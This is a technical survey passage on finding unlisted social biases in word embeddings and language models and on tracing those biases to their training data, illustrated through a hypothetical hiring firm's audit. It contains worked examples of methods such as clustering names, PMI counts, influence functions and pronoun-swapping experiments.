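In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger and colleagues give caste as an example of a bias that a test written in advance can miss. An expert in the United States may not think to test for caste discrimination, so a bias against certain Indian surnames could go unnoticed.

To find a bias nobody has listed, a program has to sort people into groups without knowing which groups matter. Researchers have formed these groups using names, links between users, and the decisions of a finished system.

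### Starting from names

Swinger and colleagues call their method Unsupervised Bias Enumeration. It takes a list of names and a set of static vectors, scales every vector to length 1, and then works as follows:

1. Clean the list. A simple classifier learns to tell names from other words, and the program drops the fifth of the names that look least like names. This should remove names such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect a month and a state.
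2. Sort the remaining names into 12 groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts vectors lying close together in the same group.
3. Sort the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 categories in the same way. These turn out to be topics such as food, jobs and sports.
4. From each category, pick the three words that best fit each name group.
5. Test whether each fit is better than chance, and keep only the associations that pass.

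In step 4, a word's score is

(x̄ − μ) · (w − ā)

where x̄ is the average vector of the group's names, μ is the average over all 12 groups, w is the word's vector and ā is the average for the word's category. A word scores highly if it differs from the rest of its category in the same direction as the group's names differ from other names. This roughly amounts to a WEAT that compares one name group with all the others. A word can go only to the name group it lies closest to, so no word appears under two groups.

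Searching through so many combinations will always turn up some words that seem to fit. Swinger and colleagues therefore test each association against a rotational null hypothesis, which supposes that the names and words are aligned at random. Their program applies the same random rotation to all the name vectors and leaves the word vectors unchanged. This keeps the name groups intact but changes the cosines between names and words. The program then picks the best words again. It repeats both steps 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rotations that give a score at least as high as the real one.

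Picking the words again after each random rotation can change the p-value a lot. Suppose the vectors are two-dimensional and a category has three words. Measured from the category's average, the words have length 1 and point at 10, 130 and 250 degrees, while the name group points at 0 degrees. The closest word is 10 degrees from the name group. A random rotation would bring that word within 10 degrees of the name group 20/360 of the time, or 5.6 per cent. But it would bring one of the three words that close 60/360 of the time, or 16.7 per cent. The second figure is the fair p-value because the program was free to choose any of the three words.

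With 12 name groups and 64 categories there are up to 768 associations to test, and about 38 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The program limits these false discoveries with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its position)/N, and accepts that association and all those before it. For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three associations pass. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted associations should be false.

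A false discovery here is an association that arose from random alignment. An association can pass the test and still be harmless, such as one between Israeli names and "shekels". It can also reflect how rare the words are rather than social groups. If rare words have something in common in the vector space, a group of rare names may be aligned with rare words in every category.

### What the names revealed

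Swinger and colleagues ran the search with American first names on three sets of static vectors. The program used no labels for gender, race or age, but the name groups differed in all three. With word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the share of women in a group ranged from 4 to 98 per cent. One group was 70 per cent Hispanic, and another consisted of evidently Israeli names, which a tester in the United States might not have thought to separate. *What's in a Name?* (2019), a study of online biographies, also found that 12 clusters of name vectors partly corresponded to race and gender.

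Many of the associations were stereotypes. Among occupations, the program matched "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman" with a group of mostly older women's names, and "translator", "interpreter" and "smuggler" with the group of mostly Hispanic names.

To check the results, the researchers showed crowd workers sets of three words and asked which group of names society would stereotypically link with each set. The workers chose from about eight groups on average, so random guessing would be right about one time in eight. Other workers then rated how offensive the confirmed associations were.

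| Vectors | Significant associations | Workers agreed with the program (%) | Rated offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72 | 35 |
| fastText | 160 | 80 | 38 |
| GloVe | 442 | 48 | 24 |

The agreement is well above chance, but it covers only the 12 strongest tests for each set of vectors. GloVe had the most associations and the lowest agreement, so a longer list does not necessarily contain more recognisable stereotypes. The check also favours biases that Americans already know, because the workers lived in the United States. Only the 37 per cent who could match most names to their groups in a preliminary exam took part. Even they could not have confirmed a stereotype they had never heard of, such as one about caste, although the search was supposed to find unfamiliar biases.

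The search would probably have missed caste too. When Swinger and colleagues used surnames instead of first names, one of the 12 groups included Lal, Haddad, Mensah, Vora and Omer. A group that mixes Indian, Arab and West African surnames is too broad to show differences between castes. The firm could run the search on Indian surnames only, but someone would first have to suspect a bias there. The choice of names also affected which groups the search found. No group of first names represented Asian Americans, although one of the surname groups was largely Asian.

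### Vectors that someone has already "debiased"

Swinger and colleagues also searched a version of the word2vec vectors that other researchers had altered to remove gender bias. The names still separated strongly by gender, into groups ranging from 5 to 99 per cent women. But the most heavily male and female groups had far fewer significant associations than in the original vectors, and the two most male groups had none. The change seems to have weakened the links between gendered names and other words without removing gender from the names' vectors.

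It had not changed other biases. A group in which 49 per cent of the people were Black was still associated with "aggravated robbery" and "aggravated assault". A WEAT for gender and careers could have given these vectors a good score without detecting these associations.

Later work also found traces of gender after such repairs. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) tested whether occupations still clustered by gender stereotype, and most repaired vectors did no better than the originals. Hiding stereotypically male and female names during training helped slightly more than removing gendered words, which suggests that much of the bias comes from names.

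Deleting the names from job applications would leave other clues, as the edited biographies showed. In the word2vec vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, and "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". An applicant's college sport could therefore affect the ranking even with the name removed. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 combinations of two name groups and two word categories, and the words showed the same pattern in 99 per cent of them. Some of this is expected because the program had picked these words for their closeness to the same names. Still, the pattern exists among the words themselves, and it could influence a ranking program.

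### Adapting the search to contextual vectors

The method assumes that each name and word has a single vector, so it does not apply directly to BERT. One solution is to search static vectors and then test the results on the contextual encoder. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, did this for groups defined by both race and gender. Their program searched GloVe for words associated with African American women. Judged against stereotypes people had listed in an earlier psychological study, it was right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. They then measured the associations in BERT and other models with CEAT, which samples many real sentences.

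Guo and Caliskan had to specify the groups in advance, so only the attributes were new. Their approach also cannot find a bias that is in the contextual encoder but not in GloVe. To search the encoder directly, the firm would need to average each word's vector over many sentences. At 100 sentences per word, the 30,000 common words would require three million sentences. For the names, it could use the same sentences and change only the name. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) did this with 1,000 Reddit comments that originally mentioned "Taylor".

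The resulting clusters may reflect how the encoder splits names into tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan found that BERT stores 61.9 per cent of white men's names as a single token, but only 8.1 per cent of Black women's names. The vectors of rare names also changed less from one sentence to another. A cluster of Black women's names might therefore form because the names are rare and split into several tokens, regardless of what BERT has learned about the people who have them.

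The problem persists in newer models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 systems that language models use to split text into tokens. Among fairly common names, 64.8 per cent of white men's names were a single token in at least one system, compared with 12.1 per cent of Black women's names. The racial gap remained after they adjusted for the frequency and length of the names. They also found that three language models, in a hiring task, differed systematically in how strongly they associated single-token and split names with competence, even when the names came from the same racial and gender group and were matched on frequency and length. The splitting may not be the cause, since the models may have seen the names in different contexts during training.

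The firm could restrict the search to single-token names, but it would then lose most of the Black women's names. A better check is to sort the names into groups by frequency and number of tokens alone, run the search on those groups, and distrust any association that also appears there.

### Starting from links between users

*Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) presents a method designed for contextual vectors from the outset. It uses homophily, the tendency of connected people to be alike. If two online forums share many users, those users probably have similar politics, and so may write about immigrants or abortion in similar ways. Researchers can then use the links between forums to find which part of BERT's vectors reflects political outlook.

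The data were comments from Reddit's political forums between 2013 and 2019. For each year, Hofmann and colleagues built a graph that connected forums with an unusually large overlap in users. The 2013 graph had 108 forums and the 2019 graph had 412. For each of 1,000 political concepts, such as "abortion" and "social security", they also averaged BERT's 768-number vectors over all the concept's uses in each forum, so that every forum had its own vector for "abortion".

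They then looked for the few dimensions that predict which forums have a link. Suppose forums A and B share users, C and D share users, and their vectors for "immigrants" have two numbers:

| Forum | Original vector | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, −2) | (1.41, −4.24) |
| B | (−2, 4) | (1.41, 4.24) |
| C | (2, −4) | (−1.41, −4.24) |
| D | (−4, 2) | (−1.41, 4.24) |

In the original vectors, A looks most like C, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, compared with −0.8 for B. After the rotation, the first number alone shows which forums belong together. The second number might reflect the length or formality of the comments, and the method can discard it.

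With 768 dimensions, a neural network has to learn the rotation. It receives the rotated vectors and the known links, mixes each forum's vector with those of its neighbours, and predicts the hidden links. Training minimises

L = Lₚ + λ₁ |RRᵀ − I|² + λ₂ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Lₚ measures errors in predicting links. The second term keeps the matrix R close to a true rotation, so that it neither adds nor removes information. In the third term, wⱼ contains all the weights that the network applies to rotated dimension j. This penalty pushes whole sets of weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding dimensions. A sparse autoencoder also picks out a few directions, but it learns them from the vectors alone, whereas this network keeps the directions that help with an outside task.

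Between 6 and 19 dimensions remained, depending on the year. Hofmann and colleagues tested them on links and concepts the network had not seen in training. The average AUROC, the probability that a real link scores higher than a missing one, was 0.692 with the remaining dimensions and 0.698 with all 768.

Shrinking the vectors therefore barely lowered the AUROC, but neither figure is high, since guessing gives 0.5. The comparison also doesn't show how much the vectors contributed, because the network could also use the known links. If A and B are both linked to E, they are likely to be linked to each other, whatever their members write about immigrants. Shuffling the vectors between forums and retraining the network would show how well it does from the links alone. There is some evidence that the vectors matter, as predictions were better for concepts whose vectors varied more between forums,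 such as "abortion" and "lgbt". This variation explained about a third of the differences in AUROC.

### Ideology or topic

Forums can share users for reasons other than ideology. Two forums about gun laws may attract the same people because of the subject, and some users visit a forum to attack its members. Comparing the same concept across forums reduces the influence of topic but does not remove it. For example, "immigrants" will have different neighbours in a forum about court cases than in one about wages, even if the members of both vote the same way.

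Hofmann and colleagues tried two ways to find out what the remaining dimensions represent. They first measured how strongly each of 972 pairs of opposites appeared in the reduced space. The strongest pairs, such as "biased/impartial" and "autocratic/democratic", were more abstract and slightly more moral in tone than the weakest, such as "north/south" and "first/second".

Their score adds the lengths of the two words' vectors, so it does not measure whether the space separates the opposites. If "biased" and "impartial" both had the vector (3, 4), the pair would score 10 even though the vectors were identical. Hofmann and colleagues report similar results with other formulas. But even a correct score would not settle the question, because abstract political words could also distinguish forums about government from forums about other subjects.

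In the second, more direct attempt, they trained a classifier to tell whether a concept's vector came from a left-wing forum, "socialism", or a right-wing one, "conservatives".

| Year | Accuracy with the reduced space (%) | Accuracy with all 768 dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 94.6 | 88.7 |
| 2016 | 90.4 | 79.2 |
| 2017 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| 2019 | 62.1 | 83.8 |

Until 2016, the reduced space did this better than the full vectors. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the later decline to Donald Trump's presidency, when support for Trump may have become a more important division than left versus right. In plots of the 2019 vectors, a forum for Trump's supporters and a forum for his opponents form separate clusters.

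This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the decline was seen. The test also compares only two forums at a time, and these can differ in topic, slang and rules as well as ideology. Other pairs of left- and right-wing forums gave similar results, so a peculiarity of one forum is less likely to be the cause. A stronger test would use left- and right-wing forums on each of several subjects, train the classifier on some subjects and test it on the others. If the classifier still recognised the left-wing forums, topic could not easily explain the result.

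A reduced space like this may miss some biases. In the 2019 figures, the full vectors still distinguished the two forums with 83.8 per cent accuracy, but the reduced space had lost most of the information that separated them. The method keeps whatever best predicts the links, so it may discard a smaller division that matters just as much to an auditor.

The firm would struggle to apply the method to its applicants because it has no record of links between them, and collecting one would raise privacy problems. The method also has a somewhat different purpose, since Hofmann and colleagues use BERT to detect how communities differ in their use of words, while Swinger and colleagues look for associations that an encoder has stored.

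### Starting from a system's decisions

If the encoder is already part of a working system, an auditor can look for groups that the system treats differently. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, for a system that did not use text. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. A 21-year-old living six kilometres from their parents would usually score 66 on the lowest vocational courses, which counted as high risk, and 44 at university, which did not. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

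The auditors used bias-aware clustering, which needs a table of people's characteristics, the system's output for each person, and a measure of treatment. Here the measure was whether the system classed the student as high risk. The procedure works as follows:

1. Set aside 20 per cent of the students for testing.
2. Put all the others in one cluster.
3. Find the cluster in which the measure varies most and split it in two by the students' characteristics. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
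4. Repeat until no more splits are possible.
5. Assign the students set aside in step 1 to the nearest cluster, and use a chi-squared test to compare the high-risk rate inside and outside each one.

Step 5 includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of clusters. With three clusters, a p-value has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

Testing on separate students prevents the program from confirming patterns it found by chance. Holstege and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which all groups received the same treatment. The clusters still appeared to differ on the data used to form them, but not on new data. Without the Bonferroni correction, the false alarm rate was well above the intended 5 per cent.

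The audit found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014.

| Cluster | Typical students | High risk (%) | Non-European migration background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At university, far from their parents | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | Often in higher professional education | 19 | 17 |
| 3 | Often in vocational education, near their parents | 50 | 41 |

The differences in high-risk rates were highly significant, but this was almost guaranteed because the program formed the clusters from the same three characteristics that the agency used to calculate the score. The more informative finding, in the last column, came from migration figures that Statistics Netherlands supplied for each combination of characteristics, not from the clustering. Without those figures, the auditors would have known only that the system often flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, and would have had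 to guess at the students' migration backgrounds.

The firm would face the same circularity if it clustered applications by their vectors and compared how often each cluster reached the top tenth. The ranking uses the same vectors, so clusters nearer to the job description would always do better. The firm should cluster by information the ranking does not use directly, such as postcode or school.

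It would also need more than 500 applications. Setting aside a fifth of 500 gives a sample of 100, of which about 10 would be in the top tenth. Suppose 6 of the 30 applicants in one cluster are selected, compared with 4 of the other 70. The selection rates are 20 and 5.7 per cent, but the p-value is about 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for three clusters.

Some versions of the test need labels as well. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes an audit of a BERT-based system for detecting disinformation, which used the same tool to find groups of social media users whose posts the system misclassified. To count the mistakes, the auditors had to know which posts were false. According to the tool's PyPI page, a commission then considered whether the difference in treatment was unfair, and judged that the risk of discrimination was low and that the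 difference could be justified under certain conditions.

| Method | What replaces labels | What a person must interpret | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised Bias Enumeration | A list of names and the vectors of common words | Which social group the names suggest, and whether the association is harmful | Groups without distinctive names, and small groups that merge with others |
| Hofmann and colleagues' reduced space | Links between the communities that wrote the texts | Whether the dimensions reflect ideology, topic or something else | Differences that do not affect who is linked to whom |
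| Bias-aware clustering | A system's decisions and people's recorded characteristics | Who is in the cluster, and whether the difference is justified | Groups that the recorded characteristics do not separate, and small groups |

### Asking a language model for suspects

Applicants with a career break have no distinctive names and no shared forum, and the firm's records may have no column for career breaks. A language model could read some of the applications and suggest checking whether career breaks affect decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Its program uses an encoder to sort the applications into 10 clusters and shows a language model three from each. The model suggests characteristics that might affect a decision. For each one, it writes two versions of many other applications, one with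 the characteristic and one without. A statistical test, again with a Bonferroni correction, compares how often only the version with the characteristic is accepted and how often only the version without it is.

A program tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, it found that one model's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when résumés showed better Spanish, a bias that earlier manual checks had not covered. It also found effects of gender and race, all favouring women and applicants with Black-associated names. Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite when they ranked résumés with encoders, so a tester should not assume the direction of a bias in advance.

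The firm could treat a place in the top tenth as acceptance and run the same test on its own ranking, but it would have to sort the results by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues discard characteristics that appear in a model's stated reasons for its decisions, and an encoder produces none. The list would therefore include accounting qualifications as well as career breaks, and better Spanish might be a fair advantage for some posts.

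*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) extracts associations from stories that a language model writes, so it needs a model that can generate text. Its groups, based on gender, race and religion, are fixed in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues' program has no fixed list of groups, but it can test only what the language model suggests when given 30 applications. If none of the 30 contains a surname that indicates caste, or the model does not recognise one, caste will be missing from its suggestions too.

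## Tracing a bias to the training text

Suppose the firm's tests show that its encoder links nursing with women. If a few documents in the training text cause this, someone could remove them and retrain the encoder. That will not help if the cause is spread across millions of documents or lies outside the text. Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) compared 39 masked-word models in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* and concluded that the training task and the way a model cuts text into tokens are also important factors.

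### Counting words

The easiest check is to count how often the text mentions each group. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, turn these counts into a representation score:

score = ½ Σ |group's share − 1/M|

where M is the number of groups. In a sample of 50 million tokens from news, web pages and Wikipedia, they found 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women. The shares are 71.6 and 28.4 per cent, so the score is ½ (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216. Equal shares would give 0, and a text that mentioned only one of the two groups would give 0.5.

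This score does not show what the text associates with each group. For that, researchers count how often group words occur near attribute words. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure gender bias by subtracting a word's PMI with male words from its PMI with female words. Suppose a program looks at all the words near "she", "daughter" and other female words, does the same for male words, and counts "nurse":

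| | "nurse" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near female words | 80 | 99,920 | 100,000 |
| Near male words | 40 | 199,960 | 200,000 |

"Nurse" makes up 0.08 per cent of the words near female words, 0.02 per cent of those near male words and 0.04 per cent overall. Its PMI is log(0.08/0.04) = 0.69 with female words and log(0.02/0.04) = −0.69 with male words. The bias is the difference, 1.39 or log 4, which means "nurse" is four times as likely to occur near female words. The ratio of the raw counts, 80 to 40, is only two because it isn't adjusted for male words being more common in the text.

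The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

1.39 ± 1.96 √(1/80 + 1/40) = 1.39 ± 0.38

or a ratio between 2.7 and 5.9. This assumes that every occurrence is independent. One long biography of a nurse could supply dozens of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues found a ratio of 3.73 for "nurse". Across many occupations, their score correlated at 0.69 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States, compared with 0.71 for two kinds of static vectors. Counts may also be less prone to errors caused by word frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that gender scores based on vectors vary with how common a word is, even in a randomly shuffled corpus, where no real association remains. The PMI score did not vary in this way, although it leaned slightly towards men at every frequency.

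### What counts miss

PMI cannot be calculated for words that never occur near one of the groups, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) found that only 42.22 per cent of the distinct words in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, occurred with both "he" and "she".

Counts also don't capture who a word refers to. "The nurse thanked him" adds to the male count even if the nurse is a woman. Counts miss indirect links too. If "she" often occurs near "ward", and "ward" near "nurse", a model may connect "she" with "nurse" even where the two never appear together.

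A model may not learn the same skew that a count finds in its training text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared a language model's whole pretraining corpus with its behaviour and found that the model amplified imbalances in the text. But in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, no model closely followed the gender that its training data most often gave each term. A count can therefore identify a likely cause of a bias, but confirming it requires changing the text and training the model again.

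### Estimating the effect of removing a document

The direct test would be to delete one document, retrain the model and measure the bias again, but nobody can afford to do this for every document in a large corpus. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a way to estimate the result for GloVe's static vectors. They define a document's contribution as

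contribution = B(original vectors) − B(vectors trained without the document)

where B is the WEAT effect size.

GloVe learns from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together. The table for the whole corpus is the sum of the tables for the individual documents, so removing a document means subtracting its counts. Brunet and colleagues then estimate each word's new vector with an influence function, a tool from statistics:

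new w ≈ w − H⁻¹g

Here g is the slope of the loss at the old vector after the subtraction, and H is the curvature of the loss. If w were a single number, a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 2 would lower it by about 0.1. To make this fast, the method holds GloVe's other parameters fixed, so that each word's vector can be updated separately. It also updates only the words on the WEAT lists, since no other vector affects the score.

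Brunet and colleagues tested the method on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. One WEAT measured whether science words lay closer to male words than arts words did. GloVe's vectors vary between training runs, which hides the effect of a single document, so they removed sets of documents and retrained several times for each set. The method's predictions explained at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the actual changes in bias. Of the 40 sets the method picked for their influence, 38 changed the bias significantly when removed, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

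In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the 10 documents with the largest estimated contributions cut the effect size by 40 per cent. Removing the 10 that a PMI-based method picked cut it by only 4 per cent. In the *New York Times* corpus, removing 0.07 per cent of the articles reversed the bias. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1 per cent of the corpus, lowered the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the articles had been picked for GloVe.

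Most of the influential articles affected the bias in ways that made sense. Obituaries of male scientists increased it, while an article on the barriers facing women in astronomy reduced it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the listed science or arts words, so a search for those words would have missed them.

A few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as a common one. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words on their lists. These results therefore do not mean that a tiny fraction of the newspaper contains most of its sexism. A supplier could exploit this sensitivity to rare words by deleting a few hundred articles, which would improve the published score and leave most other associations unchanged. The firm could guard against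 this by repeating the test without the rarest words.

### Why this does not carry over to BERT

BERT has no table of counts from which to subtract a document. It learns from one batch of passages after another, so a document's effect depends partly on what came before and after it. BERT's parameters also affect every word, so H would have to cover all 110 million of them. It would have about 12 quadrillion entries, compared with 40,000 for a GloVe vector of 200 numbers. The theory also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and BERT's loss is not.

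*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) mentions faster versions of influence functions for large models, including one that covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) are cautious about such tools in *Rewriting History*. They cite studies in which influence functions were sometimes no better than a keyword search at finding relevant documents, or gave high scores to documents that did not contain the fact in question.

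A large model's bias may not come from any single document. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied why models keep giving the same answer when many would do, such as "Monarch" when asked for a random butterfly. They searched the fine-tuning data of Olmo-3-7B, a text-generating model with public training data, for short examples that could explain 1,590 such habits. They could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. The others may come from many examples combined or from the pretraining text, which they did not search. These habits are not social biases, but a stereotype that runs through ordinary text would probably be at least as hard to trace.

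### Swapping pronouns and training again

Nadkarni and colleagues changed the text itself. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, which generate text. Its developers have published the training data in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Test a saved copy on WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the second version has "he". The model has to say which person the pronoun refers to.
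2. Keep the pairs in which the model is right when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the occupation and wrong when it does not.
3. In the stretch of training text just before that copy, find the documents that mention those occupations and switch their stereotyped pronouns to the other gender.
4. Go back to the start of the stretch and train on the altered text, with everything else unchanged.
5. Compare the result with a model retrained on the original text.

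Bias was the model's accuracy on stereotyped sentences minus its accuracy on the others. It fell for both model sizes, and for male- and female-stereotyped occupations. The smaller model started out more biased and improved more. The swaps altered only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of the tokens in each stretch.

This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between counts and bias, because the two models differed only in the pronouns and the small random variation between training runs. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times to measure that variation. But the test sets were small, with 82 and 91 sentence pairs for the smaller model and 29 and 18 for the larger. With 18 pairs, one changed answer moves the measure by 5.6 percentage points.

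All the changes came early in training, after 2,000 steps for the larger model and 5,500 for the smaller, so the effect might fade as the model reads more unaltered text. The swap was also crude because it changed pronouns anywhere in a document that mentioned the occupation, even if they didn't refer to someone in that occupation. The results therefore show that pronouns in such documents contribute to the bias, but not that pronouns next to the occupation are the main cause.

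*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to encoders. It describes swapping words to make gender-balanced text, then continuing to train BERT, RoBERTa and two related models on that text. This is more practical for a firm because it needs only the finished encoder. It is weaker for finding the cause, since a change in bias could come from the extra training itself.

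### Rebalancing a whole dataset

Görge and colleagues tested for exactly this problem, as part of a four-step procedure for finding and reducing bias in a dataset:

1. A language model proposes words for each group, and a person removes unsuitable ones. "European" had to go from the list for Christianity, for example. The final gender list had 142 pairs of words.
2. A program counts these words and computes the representation score.
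3. Language models look for stereotypes in the sentences that contain the words, rate how strong each one is, and mark the strongest for deletion.
4. A program replaces words for the larger groups with words for the smaller ones, for instance "he" with "she".

They compared two versions of the last step. The simple version makes each possible replacement with a probability of one half. The careful version skips sentences about politics or history and uses a language model to check that the new sentence is grammatical and plausible. A person then judged 100 decisions of each kind.

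| | Original score | Simple version | Careful version | Correct, simple (%) | Correct, careful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40 | 77 |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23 | 78 |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6 | 46 |

The careful version worked well for gender but barely changed the scores for age and religion. A writer has to choose a pronoun in almost any sentence about a person, but usually mentions age or religion only when it matters to the meaning. The simple version produced much lower scores for age and religion, but most of its decisions were wrong.

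Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three text-generating models, with 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the data they had altered for gender. Many earlier studies compared a fine-tuned model only with the original, but they added a control, a model fine-tuned on unaltered text. The table gives some results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show the representation score for the model's completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a ...".

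| Further training | Stereotypes preferred in CrowS-Pairs (%) | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 0.29 towards men | 0.21 towards women |
| Unaltered text | 60.3 | 0.30 towards men | 0.10 towards women |
| Simple version | 63.1 | 0.14 towards women | 0.35 towards women |
| Careful version | 62.5 | 0.03 towards men | 0.24 towards women |

On CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 per cent is neutral, fine-tuning on unaltered text gave the best result. Without this control, a reader might have credited the altered data with the drop from 64.1 to 62.5. Differences this small may also be partly due to chance. On the other standard bias tests too, fine-tuning on unaltered text often did as well as on altered text.

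The altered data did change the sentence completions. The careful version almost removed the preference for men in male-stereotyped jobs and the simple version reversed it, but both increased the preference for women in the other jobs. The program had only replaced male words with female ones, so the model learned to mention women more often whatever the job. A score averaged over all the jobs could have hidden this.

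A firm that rebalances its data should therefore test the retrained encoder as well as the data, and compare that encoder with a copy trained for just as long on the original text. The experiment does not show what would happen if developers rebalanced all the text from the start. The altered dataset had 18.7 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the text these models had already been trained on.

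### Guessing a slant that nobody can see

Word lists cannot reveal a bias if the text never mentions its subject. Researchers have shown that a language model told to favour the United Kingdom, for example, can pass on that preference to a model trained on its short answers to unrelated questions, even after filters remove every explicit reference to the country. This matters for encoders because some developers, including the Qwen3 team, now train them on text written by language models.

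Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, try to identify the hidden subject from embeddings. They embed each answer with a small Sentence-BERT encoder, subtract the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and average the differences over the dataset. If the differences for three answers are (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0), their average is (1, 0). The second number varies with the question and cancels out, leaving the small shift that all the answers share. They then list the 20 words or phrases whose vectors are closest in direction to this average.

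Jürß and Liò tested datasets with five hidden subjects: the United Kingdom, New York City, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. They counted a subject as detected if at least one of the 20 terms was related to it. When they could subtract the answers of an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the data, the best version of their method detected the right subject 97 per cent of the time and a given wrong one 7 per cent of the time. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, was 0.83. When they had to use other models' answers, the figures were 57 per cent, 11 per cent and 0.46.

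These scores come from the best of eight versions in each case. The others scored as low as 0.40 with the right model and −0.06 without it, and an auditor would not know in advance which version to trust. Part of the difficulty is that each model has its own style, so if the auditor subtracts another model's answers, the average reflects that difference as well as the bias.

The method finds a general area more reliably than an exact subject. It confused Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom, and its closest words for Catholicism included "compassion" and "spirituality". It also cannot show whether the data are biased for or against a subject. Every dataset in the test was slanted throughout and had only one bias, so bias would be harder to trace in a real collection with a few slanted documents. The firm could use a list of 20 words to help decide what to test next, but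 an unremarkable list would not show that the data are clean.

### When the training data are not public

Most of these methods need the training text, which many suppliers keep secret. The firm can still ask for summary statistics. *The Pile* (2021) reports some for its own collection, including that "military" and "criminal" occur more often with "he", and "married" and "happy" more often with "she". Görge and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires checks for bias in data, which gives the firm a reason to insist.

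A public collection can sometimes replace the secret training text. About three quarters of BERT's training text came from English Wikipedia, so the firm could compute PMI on a copy of Wikipedia from before BERT's release in 2018. Wikipedia would be a poor substitute for an encoder trained on web pages. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), a case study of BERT, reports that the web collection CC-100 is more negative than Wikipedia about the identity groups it measured, and that larger models learned this negativity.

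The firm could also train an open model on a suspected kind of text and see whether the same bias appears. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) did this because training large models from scratch was too expensive. After fine-tuning on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, sentences about the model's own group ("We are ...") were 361 per cent more likely to be positive, compared with 86 per cent before. Sentences about outsiders ("They are ...") were 550 per cent more likely to be negative, compared with 82 per cent before. This shows that partisan text can produce such a bias, but not that it did so in any particular supplier's model.

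If the firm must explain where a bias came from, it should start with an encoder whose training data is public. To repeat the pronoun experiment, it would also need the order of the training text, saved copies of the model, and the state of the training program when each copy was saved. If it fine-tunes the encoder on its own documents, it has all of these for that last stage, and can save a copy of the encoder before fine-tuning begins.

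## Checking whether a bias score predicts unequal treatment

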